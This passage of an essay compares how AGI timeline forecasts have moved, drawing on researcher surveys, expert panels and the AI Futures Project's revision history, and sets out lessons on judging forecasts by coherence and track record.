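Forecasts of fusion mostly slipped. Forecasts of AGI have moved in both directions, and recently much more often towards the present.

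An early poll gave dates close to those of today's panels. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median forecast gave an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Researchers at AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. In 2022 the median date for machines better than people at every task was 2060, which was 38 years away. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median was 2047, which was 24 years away.

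A forecast date can move earlier like that only because of good news or different respondents, and both probably contributed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months before the 2023 survey, but the survey also expanded that year from two publication venues to six (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*). About 15% of the people contacted took part. Any combined curve also depends on how the analyst fits and merges the individual answers (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

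The wording of the question matters even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs is hard to explain by capability alone. Some respondents may have been thinking about how slowly employers would adopt the machines, and if they weren't, their answers are inconsistent.

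The latest expert panel does not expect AGI any sooner. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chances of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 fall to 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts their even-chance date around 2057. The panel also closed before the Millennium result and METR's report.

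The AI survey followed the same people over time, unlike the fusion and car surveys. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose modestly, so this rise, at least, doesn't come from new members. Superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as experts. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale.

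The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published the best record of revisions. Its milestones vary, but the direction of each change is clear.

| Date of revision | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the group's earlier model |
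| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Several | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Kokotajlo moved from an even chance before 2029 to likely in 2027 |

The forecast first slipped before the scenario came out, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept its title because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year, even though his median was later. Readers who treated 2027 as the group's median were mistaken from the start. When the later dates appeared that winter, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling".

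Much of the December slip came from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR estimated that the speed-up was ahead of the original scenario. Even the project's most aggressive forecast, made that August, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. An outcome that unlikely should make forecasters question their model as well as change their dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but found no firm answer. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

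Others revised their forecasts at the same time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI was less useful because it learned poorly on the job, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the new dates were closer to the truth but complained that people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago", which is the kind of delay Nordhaus's test of forecast revisions is meant to detect. He also worried that some people were now going too far.

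The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier, so they aren't simply postponing arrival every year, but random changes of mind would also go both ways, so this doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. The last three changes were all towards earlier dates, which proves little because a coherent forecaster would make three revisions in the same direction about one time in four.

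### Which lessons travel

Some lessons from fusion and driverless cars apply to any forecast, including forecasts of AGI. Forecasters should name a milestone that others can check, give the probability of reaching it by each of several years, and put a separate probability on any condition, such as continued funding or no pause in development. Readers should give less weight to dates from people who benefit from them, including company heads who are raising money and campaigners who want a pause, since an early date strengthens their case.

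Forecasts of AGI should be coherent too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60%. If 2029 begins without such an AI, Erdil will have given that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 40%, so an observer who had trusted them equally should put 67% on Erdil. If the AI has arrived, the observer should put 75% on Kokotajlo. After a miss, Erdil should still move his 2040 median for full automation later, unless there has been good news.

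Other lessons depend on the technology. The 65% average delay of nuclear plants is a reasonable correction for a fusion plant and for the data centres that AI companies build, but not for a discovery in software. The need for 99.9999% reliability delays self-driving taxis but not the proof of a theorem. AI research is about seventy years old, roughly the age of fusion research, so the formula for elapsed years gives AGI the same 12.5% chance in the next decade. The formula could instead count research effort. If the total effort to date doubles every two years, the next two years will contain as much as all the previous ones, and the chance of success is 50% in those two years and 97% over ten. Fusion spent much of its history on a shrinking budget, so counting effort instead of years could lower its forecast. For AI, the same change raises the forecast so much that it is a good reason not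 to rely on the formula for either technology.
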